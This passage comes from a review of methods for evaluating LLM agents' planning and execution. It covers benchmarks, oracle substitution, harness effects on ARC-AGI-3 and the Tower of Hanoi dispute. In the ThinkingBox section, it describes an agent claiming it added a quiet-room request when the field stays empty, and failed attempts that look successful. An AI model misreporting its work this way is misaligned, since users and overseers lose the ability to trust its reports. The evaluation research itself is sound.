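|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | The plan aims at the wrong thing | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Incomplete task | The plan leaves out part of the task or stops too soon | 2.9% | 0.8% |
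| Broken constraint | The plan ignores an explicit instruction | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| Faulty logic | A step relies on something that earlier steps haven't supplied | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Misused tool | The plan uses a tool wrongly | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| Hallucination | The plan relies on invented facts or tools | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Faulty logic in an everyday plan is like a failed precondition in Blocksworld, except that a language model has to detect it because there is no formal rule for a program to check.

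Of the 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best on whole plans, getting 74.5% of them right, and it got 77.4% of next steps right. GPT-4o got only 19.5% of whole plans right but 57.6% of next steps. Because the whole-plan and next-step questions cover different cases, Sun and colleagues also compared results on 300 tasks common to both, counting only predictions of a single next action. On average, the models got 76.1% of these actions right but only 42.3% of the whole plans. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which got 87.3% of the actions and 80.0% of the plans right.

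The percentages for whole plans and next steps are hard to compare. Whole plans average about 12 steps. If GPT-5 had an independent 87.3% chance of getting each step right, only about 20% of its 12-step plans would be free of errors, yet the grader accepted 80%. The marking instructions probably explain part of this gap. For next steps, the grader must count any potential error as an error, while for whole plans it mainly considers whether the plan would solve the task. Comparing models within one format is safer, and the models rank in nearly the same order in both. Planning ability may still have separate parts, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence for two.

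Irrelevant tools made whole plans much worse. On 150 tasks, Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that suited the subject but couldn't help, such as one that fetches a company's logo during an analysis of its shares. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 22 points on whole plans, from 77.3% to 55.4%, but by less than 7 points on next steps.

Much of the larger fall may come from a marking rule that counts a plan as wrong if it uses any added tool, even if the plan would still have worked. For example, fetching a logo wastes a step but wouldn't ruin the analysis. With the added tools available, GPT-5 made tool errors in about 24% of plans, compared with 2.3% of ordinary whole plans, a rise about as large as the fall in accuracy.

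The impossible tasks test whether a model notices that it lacks the means to complete them. GPT-5 declined 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements and 75% of those with a necessary tool missing. It declined only 40% of those with missing information, such as a request that refers to an earlier phone call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined just 16% of the tasks with a missing tool. A model that plans well with the right tools may therefore fail to notice when it doesn't have them.

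### Whether better plans give better results

Sun and colleagues checked their grades against execution on 400 tasks, 200 each from ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, two benchmarks in which agents carry out tasks in a controlled environment. Three models each wrote a plan for every task and carried it out. Gemini 3 Pro then criticised the original plan, and the model that wrote it revised it once and carried out the new version. Results improved for all three models on both benchmarks. Scores rose by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 on ToolSandbox, which measures how closely the agent follows an expected course, and the average reward on τ²-bench rose by 0.03 to 0.07.

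This is useful evidence that the criticisms identify real faults, but the critic could see information about the correct solutions, which an ordinary reviewer would lack. Its instructions were not to reveal the solutions, but even a remark that the plan skips a prerequisite tells the model where to look. Sun and colleagues did not test a critic without access to the solutions.

Success in offline planning is an imperfect guide to success online. Grades improved far more than results on τ²-bench, where the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that passed rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, while its reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Models with better first plans also did not always execute better. On ToolSandbox, 75.5% of Qwen3-VL-235B's first plans passed, compared with 61.5% of GPT-4o's, but the two models scored almost the same when they carried them out (79.1 and 79.2).

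### How far to trust the grader

People had also marked 720 of the benchmark's answers, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them on whether an answer was correct 92.2% of the time. Without the reference solutions, agreement fell to 80.8%. Even with the solutions, people rejected about one in ten of the answers that Gemini accepted. Gemini scored ten of the 12 models higher than the human markers did, including itself, and scored GPT-5 slightly lower. Each comparison uses only about 60 answers per model, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

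Other researchers report similar problems. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with their model grader on 43 of 50 final results and 41 of 50 checks on whether a step had achieved its purpose. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports substantial noise when leading models grade research and coding tasks against detailed criteria. A majority vote over several gradings helped, but each extra grading helped less.

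A grader may also be unable to do the task it is grading, an objection that *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) raises. In PlanBench, GPT-4 was correct only 58.6% of the time when asked to decide whether a plan was valid and to identify the fault if it wasn't. Newer models plan much better, but the plans they grade also come from better planners. The method is weakest when a model plans better than any available grader, which is also when evaluators concerned about dangerous abilities most need a reliable result.

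One possible remedy is to turn the plan into a formal description that a conventional program can check, as in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025). But a language model writes that description, and if the model leaves out a precondition, the program may accept a bad plan.

A reference solution makes grading more reliable if it is correct. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports faults in the reference answers of Google's Natural Plan benchmark, which was inspected after models did well at scheduling meetings but badly at planning trips. A grader may also mark down a good plan because it differs from the reference. Sun and colleagues told their grader not to do this, and the remaining effect was small. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human markers on 98.1% of the 213 correct answers that followed the reference and 92.6% of the 54 that didn't.

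### What a written plan leaves out

In the whole-plan format, the model can't react to what its tools return. Under the standard instructions in the Agent Planning Benchmark, it must write a single sequence of tool calls and assume that every tool works. It can write "book the room that step 1 found", but it can't add a step that applies only if every room is taken. The format gives no credit for leaving some decisions until the hotels have replied, as a sensible person organising a meeting would.

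A first draft can also understate what a model can do. InternVL3.5-241B, an open-weight model, got 22.0% of whole plans right at the first attempt. Its score rose to 51.3% after it reviewed its own drafts against the six error types, and to 60.0% after Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them. A general request to look for mistakes raised the score only to 28.7%, so much of the gain came from telling the model what the grader would check. The result still shows how much a planning score depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance.

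Finally, a plan has to be based on some set of tools, even if none of them ever runs. In the earlier notation, the evaluator chooses a hypothetical set of affordances F and tests how well the model would use it. A model without a bank account can get full marks for a plan that includes paying a deposit. The score therefore depends on which tools are listed, and adding even useless ones can change it.

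A fixed list also makes it hard to see whether the model could get tools that aren't on it. In the benchmark's missing-tool tasks, the correct answer is to decline, so a model that devised a way to obtain the tool would probably get no credit. Formal problems can include obtaining tools, but only in ways the designer wrote into the rules. In Spanner, one of the domains that Corrêa and colleagues used, an agent must collect spanners from several places before it can tighten the nuts at a gate. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 standard Spanner problems. They could plan to collect tools when the rules described how, but the test could not show whether they would find a way that the rules didn't include.

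## Testing the same model as planner and as actor

A written plan can pass every check and still fail when the model that wrote it has to carry it out. Evaluators can measure the difference by giving one model the same tasks twice, once asking for a complete plan and once letting it act, and subtracting one score from the other. They can also have the model do every stage of the task except one and supply a perfect result for that stage, such as a plan they know is correct. If the score rises, the model was losing points at that stage.

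### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) compared four models as planners and as actors on 50 tasks in five domains. Three domains are standard planning puzzles, including Blocksworld. In the two new domains, the model assigns computer traffic to servers or hospital patients to suitable beds. Each domain has eight tasks with a solution and two without, and the shortest solutions range from 2 to 63 actions.

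The models read each task in plain English and never see the formal version behind it. A program uses that formal version to check every action, as in PlanBench.

In the offline test, a model receives the full description and returns either a complete plan or a statement that the task is impossible. In the online test, it works through tools. Some tools return the task description, the objects, the rules for each action or the current state. One other tool changes the world by carrying out a single action, and it returns only an acknowledgement. If the action is impossible in the current state, the attempt ends immediately and counts as a failure. If a call contains a misspelt name, the model gets an error message and can try again.

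Each model attempted every task with six prompting methods offline and three scaffolds online, for 1,200 offline attempts and 600 online. The best scaffold was ReAct, in which the model writes some brief reasoning and makes one tool call per turn. The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Offline, plain request | Offline, best prompting method | Online, ReAct |
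|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

Every model did worse when it acted. GPT-4o solved 31 tasks offline when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, but only 16 online. This comparison somewhat favors planning, because it uses the best of six planning methods and the best of only three acting methods. When the offline prompt simply asks for a plan, the gap shrinks from 15 tasks to 7. But that prompt doesn't ask the model to reason first, while ReAct does, so this comparison may understate the gap.

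The models also rarely detected that a task was impossible, doing so in 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly gave up on a solvable task in only one of 1,440 attempts.

### Why acting should be no harder than planning

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, in their benchmark, acting need never give a worse result than planning. Take any offline planner P, and build an agent from it as follows:

1. The agent makes c information-gathering calls, which together return everything in the task description.
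2. It runs P on that description without acting, and gets a plan π.
3. It carries out the actions in π in order and then declares the task finished. If P says that the task is impossible, the agent says so too.

The online task starts in the same state as the offline one, and each action always has the same effect. If π passes the offline check, every step must therefore be possible online as well, and the last step must reach the goal. The agent makes c calls to read the task, |π| calls to act and one to finish, so it succeeds whenever

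c + |π| + 1 ≤ K

where K is the number of calls that the benchmark allows. Here c is 4, and K is three times the length of the shortest valid plan, with a minimum of 20. If the shortest plan has 10 actions, an agent that finds it needs 15 calls and may make 30. Every successful offline plan in the experiment fitted within the limit.

The environment therefore can't explain why the models did worse online. The shortfall comes from the agent, which includes the scaffold as well as the model. The proof shows that a scaffold that makes the model finish its plan before taking any action would do as well as the offline planner. ReAct doesn't require this, so a developer might close much of GPT-4o's gap without changing the model.

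The proof also requires that the environment not change between planning and acting. If a hotel sells its last room after the model writes its plan but before the model books the room, a plan that was valid when written will fail.

### How the agents failed

The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. Impossible actions caused 84% of the online failures on solvable tasks.

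An offline planner can't check anything and still did better, so too little checking can't be the whole explanation. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to actions one at a time before they had a complete plan. A third scaffold, in which the same model has to approve each action before it happens, didn't help. Impossible actions ended about as many attempts as before, and 15% of attempts on solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% under ReAct.

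The rule that one impossible action ends the attempt calls for some caution, because it removes an advantage that acting normally has over planning, the chance to learn from a failed action. Trying to book a room that someone else has taken, for example, usually produces an error message and does no damage. The rule doesn't favour planning directly, since a single impossible step also invalidates an offline plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose it to represent settings where a wrong action is unsafe, and they accept that a milder rule would help the online agents.

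The age of the models matters more. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers chose models without training in long reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models plan far better on formal problems. A model that reasons at length before its first action may already do what the agent in the proof does. The experiment shows that a large gap between planning and acting can exist in a simple, fully predictable world, but it doesn't measure the gap for current models.

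### Supplying the facts

An evaluator can locate more precisely where a model loses points by substituting perfect output for one stage of a task. Suppose the task consists of gathering facts, making a plan and executing it. The evaluator first runs the model on the whole task, then supplies the correct output for one stage and runs it again. An offline test with a formal checker already makes this substitution for the execution stage, because the checker assumes flawless execution.

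*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the method to separate planning from gathering information. The benchmark contains 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days, with conditions such as a budget or a ban on flying. In the full version, the agent searches about four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary. In the planning-only version, it receives the relevant records at the start and needs no tools.

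GPT-4-Turbo met every condition in 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when it did its own research, and in 4.4% when it received the facts. Poor research clearly hurt its plans, since on the easiest requests the share of itineraries with a sensible route between cities rose from 44.5% to 99.4% when the model received the facts. But even with the facts, it failed more than 95% of the 1,000 requests, so most would have failed however well it had searched.

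Besides facts, the substitute included destination cities that Xie and colleagues took from itineraries written by people, so they made one of the planning decisions for the model. This may have contributed as much to the improvement in routes as the facts did. Both versions also end with a written itinerary, and the agent never books anything, so they separate planning from information-gathering but don't test actions that change the world.

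These scores predate *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), which turned TravelPlanner into a training environment for agents. A high score from a later model may therefore partly reflect training on similar trips.

### Supplying the plan

The opposite substitution gives the model a correct plan and leaves it to carry the plan out. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, did this with telephone support. A customer, played by another language model, has a fault such as missing mobile data. The agent can change settings on the company's side, but only the customer can operate the phone, for example by turning off aeroplane mode. Barres and colleagues ran 114 of these tasks in three modes:

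- In the default mode, the agent has to find the fault and guide the customer through the repair.
- In the no-user mode, the agent reads a summary of the problem and controls all the tools itself, including the phone.
- In the oracle-plan mode, the agent receives the correct sequence of steps for both sides and has to get the customer to do their part.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default mode. Both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, did better when given the correct plan, and o4-mini gained more. Removing the customer also raised GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Barres and colleagues attribute this improvement to no longer having to communicate or share control. But removing the customer also gives the agent direct control of the phone, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from not having to explain things.

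In the oracle-plan mode, an agent can still fail because the customer misunderstands. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) removes this complication as well. Each model gets a list that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 12 and "grape" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18. The task measures only execution, because the words are the plan and the list contains all the necessary knowledge.

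Almost every model got the first step right. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this experiment, answered without reasoning first, it had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

Small errors add up quickly over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then approximately

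H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance with about 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, although the better model can execute plans ten times as long.

In practice, accuracy also fell during the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's record of earlier turns. When they inserted wrong totals, the model made more mistakes in later turns. When they corrected the record, very large models remained almost perfect for 100 turns. Asking a model to reason step by step didn't remove this weakness, but it was absent in the versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps leading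 models could execute in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 executed 2,176, and Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 432.

Those limits are probably out of date. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, cite an estimate from the evaluator METR that leading models in 2026 complete half of tasks more than sixteen hours long. METR's tasks also require planning, so the estimate doesn't isolate execution, but a model that lost its place after a few steps couldn't complete half of such long tasks.

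Sinha and colleagues have models add up numbers, which changes nothing outside the model's own text. They therefore measure a second ability, separate from planning, and not the model's affordances. Two models with the same tools and equally good plans can still differ in their power to act because one makes more mistakes in carrying out its plan.

### Supplying the clicks

Some agents can choose an action on a web page but can't find the right button for it. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) tested a model that views a page and describes the next action in words. A separate step, called grounding, turns the description into a click on a particular part of the page. When the researchers replaced grounding with a perfect substitute, so that each description led to the correct click, the agent completed 50% of its tasks on live websites. The best automatic grounding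 methods fell 20–25% short of that.

Supplying a perfect click can make up for a vague plan as well as bad aim. If the model outputs only "choose the cheaper one", whoever supplies the click has to work out which item that is, and may do some of the model's planning for it. The same work found that results on live websites differed a good deal from results on saved tasks, mainly because the same task can be completed in several ways.

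Web agents have improved greatly since then. A leaderboard from the vendor Steel.dev lists a 2026 agent at 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a different set of web tasks. The leaderboard is weak evidence for the exact figure, but an agent that completes nearly every task can't be misplacing many clicks. The same leaderboard lists a best score of 88.2% on τ-bench, which preceded τ²-bench and has no telephone tasks.

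### Stating the right choice and taking another

A model can also work out the right action and then do something else, even when the action is only a word in its answer. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this the knowing-doing gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They placed Google's Gemma 2 models in an imaginary room with several buttons, each with a different average reward that the model has to discover by pressing. A good player sometimes tries a button it has rarely pressed, in case that button is better.

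Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion weights, to calculate a value for each button by a standard method and always press the button with the highest value. A button's value is high if it has paid well or if the player has rarely tried it. At each step, the model wrote out the calculation and then named its choice, so the researchers could compare the two.

The model's calculation pointed to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, however, the model pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the right button only 21% of the time. Training that rewarded good results made smaller versions of the model explore more, but they still explored too little.

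This test compares planning and acting within a single answer, so forgetting and tool errors can't explain the difference. The result is a problem for evaluators who grade a model's written reasoning, because a sound explanation may not reliably predict what the model does next. However, Gemma 2 is small and old by current standards, and Schmied and colleagues call for tests of leading models.

The researchers also made the model try every button once at the start, so it did not have to explore on its own. With this help, the largest model performed nearly as well as the standard method. Much of its trouble therefore came from failing to gather information rather than from misusing the information it had.

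### Checking what the agent changed

Where a task has no formal rules, evaluators need another way to tell whether an agent has succeeded. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. A grader who reads only the conversation might pass this attempt.

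ThinkingBox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), grades the records that an agent leaves behind. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the company's databases. At the end, a program compares the databases with the correct final state, so the agent can take any route but must make every necessary change and no others. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades 224 office tasks in a similar way.

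Each model attempted every ThinkingBox task 20 times.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 of 507 | 241 of 507 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 of 507 | 231 of 507 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 of 507 | 68 of 507 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Kimi K3 can solve many more tasks occasionally and far fewer dependably. A company that wants its bookings handled correctly should care most about the last column. An evaluator worried about a dangerous task should look at the middle column, since a single success may be enough to cause harm.

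Li and colleagues also examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent finished normally after using at least one tool that changes records, so the attempt could easily have looked successful. In 43%, it left an unwanted change behind.

ThinkingBox measures the whole system in action, without a matching test of planning. Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures on average to tool errors or failed searches from which the agent never recovered. But under their rules, a failure gets this label whenever it fits, even if the agent also made the wrong change, so the figure doesn't show that the plans were sound. To find out whether they were, an evaluator would have to give the agents a correct plan, as in τ²-bench, and run the tasks again.

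### Why the parts may not add up

Subtracting scores is simple, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose an office agent has to arrange 100 meetings. Its plans are correct for 80 of them, and it executes any plan without a slip half the time, whether or not the plan is correct. An evaluator with perfect substitutes for both stages would get four scores:

| | The agent executes | Perfect execution |
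|---|---|---|
| The agent's own plan | 40 | 80 |
| Perfect plan | 50 | 100 |

The agent scores 80 as a planner and 40 as an actor, so execution errors seem to account for 40 failures. Supplying a perfect plan raises its score from 40 to 50, so planning errors seem to account for another 10. But the agent fails to arrange 60 meetings in total. For the other 10, the plan was wrong and the agent would also have made a mistake executing it, so correcting only one fault doesn't get them arranged.

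The number of failures attributed to planning or execution also depends on the order of the substitutions. If the evaluator corrects the plans first, planning accounts for 10 failures and execution for 50. If the evaluator corrects execution first, planning accounts for 20 and execution for 40. In this example, multiplying the two success rates gives the overall success rate (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), but only because slips are equally likely with good and bad plans.

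Multiplication also fails when the agent can improve its plan as it works. Suppose it notices 12 of its 20 faulty plans after a hotel turns it down, repairs them, and carries out half of the repaired plans without error. It now arranges 46 meetings, and perfect plans would add only 4. An evaluator who saw only this small gain might conclude that the agent plans almost perfectly, although one in five of its original plans was wrong.

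Giving a model a correct component can make results worse. In τ²-bench, more detailed instructions for each type of fault slightly helped agents that had to find their own solution, but lowered the scores of agents that already had the correct plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions confused the agents that had the plan. In TravelPlanner, GPT-4-Turbo respected hotels' minimum stays in 46.8% of the easiest requests when it did its own research, but in only 37.4% when it was given the facts. This may be because the itineraries it researched itself often left out details, and an itinerary without a hotel can't violate a minimum stay.

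Evaluators can avoid some of these mistakes by publishing all four scores instead of a single difference and stating exactly what each substitute supplied. Readers can learn little from a small gain with a perfect plan unless they also know how often the agent's own plans were correct.

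## Changing the tools while keeping the model fixed

Evaluators can leave all the work to the model and change its tools, instead of giving part of the work to a perfect substitute. Running one model with two sets of tools measures how much the extra tools help that model. To measure how much better one model uses a set of tools than another, evaluators can run both models with that set. They need both comparisons because the same tool may help one model far more than another.

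### Two models and two toolsets

Suppose an evaluator gives an older and a newer model the same 100 delivery-scheduling problems. Each model attempts them once with only a notes file and once with both a notes file and a code interpreter. The table shows how many problems each model solves, using invented numbers.

| | Notes only | Notes and interpreter | Tool effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 40 | +10 |
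| Newer model | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Model effect | +20 | +40 | |

The average tool effect is 20 problems and the average model effect is 30. The interaction is the amount by which the tool effect depends on the model. If Y(m, t) is the score of model m with toolset t, then

interaction = [Y(new, interpreter) − Y(new, notes)] − [Y(old, interpreter) − Y(old, notes)] = 30 − 10 = 20

With the interpreter, the newer model solves 50 more problems than the older model does with notes alone. Changing only the model would add 20, and changing only the tools would add 10. The other 20 appear only when both change, so an evaluator can't credit them to either change alone. The newer model may gain more from the interpreter because it writes programs that work.

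An evaluator who tested the interpreter only with the older model would report a gain of 10 problems, a third of the gain for the newer model. A developer could judge a tool harmless based on such a result and leave it in place for the next model.

The two runs must also differ only in their tools. If the run with the interpreter gets twice as much time, some of the apparent tool effect comes from the extra time.

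### The same games in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score gives credit only for completed levels, and less if the player needs more actions than people did. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) doesn't count tool calls or reasoning steps as actions because they don't alter the game, so a model can reason at length without lowering its score.

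ARC Prize tests models in two harnesses, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, summarising them when they outgrow the available space.

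The table compares GPT-6 Astra with the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT-6.2 figures are ARC Prize's, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter | Harness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | +37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | +29.7 |
| Model effect | +7.6 | +0.1 | |

The interaction is −7.5 points: the adapter raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by less than GPT-6 Astra's because the newer model had less left to gain. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra was missing 37.3 points, and the adapter recovered 37.2 of them. GPT-6.2 Astra was missing 29.7, and the adapter recovered them all. An evaluator who used only the adapter would see almost no difference between the two models.

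The effect of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting follows a similar pattern. Raising it from low to maximum increased the model's score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", 34 percentage points more than it scored in the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

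Both harnesses offer the same moves, so the adapter gives a model no extra power to act in the games. It helps the model think by improving its memory of its own work.

OpenAI had traced the problem about five weeks earlier, using an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

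### Which harness makes a fair test

ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. Tools such as code execution are off unless a test's published settings list them. The foundation avoids web search because a model's queries could leak unpublished tasks. It also believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface.

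When the benchmark launched, the official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the foundation wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who had built a system for the task. In one result from that time, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the harness evidently contained much of the solution to the familiar game.

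OpenAI objects that a minimal harness isn't neutral either. The company trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them in conditions they were never meant for. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize has largely accepted the objection and now reports both results, labelled separately.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a rule for what testers may use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. They may not use harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. They may use general settings that are available to every customer, even if these differ between companies, as long as they report the settings and the cost. Chollet conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue", since two models may no longer face quite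 the same test.

Readers who compare models on a leaderboard can also be comparing harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The Opus 5 score dates from July, before ARC Prize began to report adapter results, and the GPT-6.2 score comes from the adapter, so the 70-point gap reflects differences in both model and harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own software.

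In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) support the developer's self-reported figure by citing several hand-refined harnesses with which both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol achieve a full score on the public games. They also warn that when an engineer redesigns a harness after studying a system's failures, the improvement may reflect the engineer's understanding rather than the system's ability to adapt. Opus 5 can clearly play these games in some setup, but the scores don't show how much the harness contributes.

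### Results with other tools and scaffolds

Laboratories often publish scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools and 45.8% with search and code execution. That month, Moonshot AI reported 23.9% and 44.9% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Gemini led by 13.6 points without tools and 0.9 points with them.

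Tools apparently made up for most of Kimi's disadvantage, but the comparison is loose because the companies used different tools and Moonshot AI left out the questions with images. Search makes the work easier, but it also supplies facts and may even turn up a published answer. The exam mostly tests expert knowledge, so these gains are weak evidence about planning. Newer models also score higher.

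A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. In *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in their developers' own coding products and found no significant improvement over METR's simpler scaffolds. This may be because the simpler scaffolds already let the models run code and keep a record of their work. Replacing the Standard harness in ARC-AGI-3 had a much larger effect because that harness left out something the model relied on.

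Robotics researchers face the same problem. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) cites a system that performed substantially better when its designers added a memory of past attempts without changing the planner or the model that moves the robot. It also notes that different teams tested GPT-6 Astra on one robot benchmark with different sources of task knowledge and different limits on the number of actions, so their scores are hard to compare.

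### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, a dispute about puzzles showed how much can depend on what a test lets a model use. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has

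2ⁿ − 1 moves

or 7 moves for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had no tools and had to write out every move, and a program checked the list.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to zero on puzzles above a certain size. Near that size, they also began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

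Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose first version listed the language model Claude Opus as a co-author. He argues that the test failed to separate reasoning from the ability to write out a long answer, because the longest solutions exceed the models' output limits. He also shows that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so models lost marks for not solving them. When Lawsen asked several models to write a program that would print the moves for the fifteen-disc Tower of Hanoi, their programs were correct. This was a small, informal trial, and Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke.

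The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct and serious. The output limit explains less of the models' failure. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for thirteen discs needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. But models were already failing at around ten discs, where a solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. Small slips explain those failures better. By the formula pⁿ from the discussion of execution, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves without error, and one that gets 99% right has almost no chance.

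Shojaee and colleagues' own experiment supports this reading. They put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Supplying the method amounts to supplying a correct plan, and since that didn't help, the models were probably losing most of their points in execution.

Later work found that both the model and the test setup affected the results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages to ease the output limit, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs. They solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, reasoning models outperformed non-reasoning models at every level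 of difficulty.

A program for the Tower of Hanoi is short and appears in many textbooks, so writing one may require only memory. A computer then runs the program to produce the thousands of moves. The models' success with tools therefore shows that they knew a working method, but without tools they couldn't carry it out for long. Neither result measures how well a model would devise a method for an unfamiliar puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues have since found models that write valid plans of more than 1,000 steps without tools, so the collapse wasn't a lasting limit.

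### Why a low score is weak evidence

A test can show that an ability is present far more easily than that it is absent. If a model succeeds reliably, and nobody gave it the answer, it has the ability. If it fails, the cause may be a clumsy prompt, a missing memory or too little time. In symbols, let Y(m, s) be the score of model m in setup s, and let S contain every setup that leaves the work to the model. Then

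best performance of m = the largest Y(m, s) for any s in S

An evaluator can try only a few of these setups, so the best observed score is a lower bound on what the model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. A conclusion in July that the model couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have been disproved within weeks, without any change to its weights.

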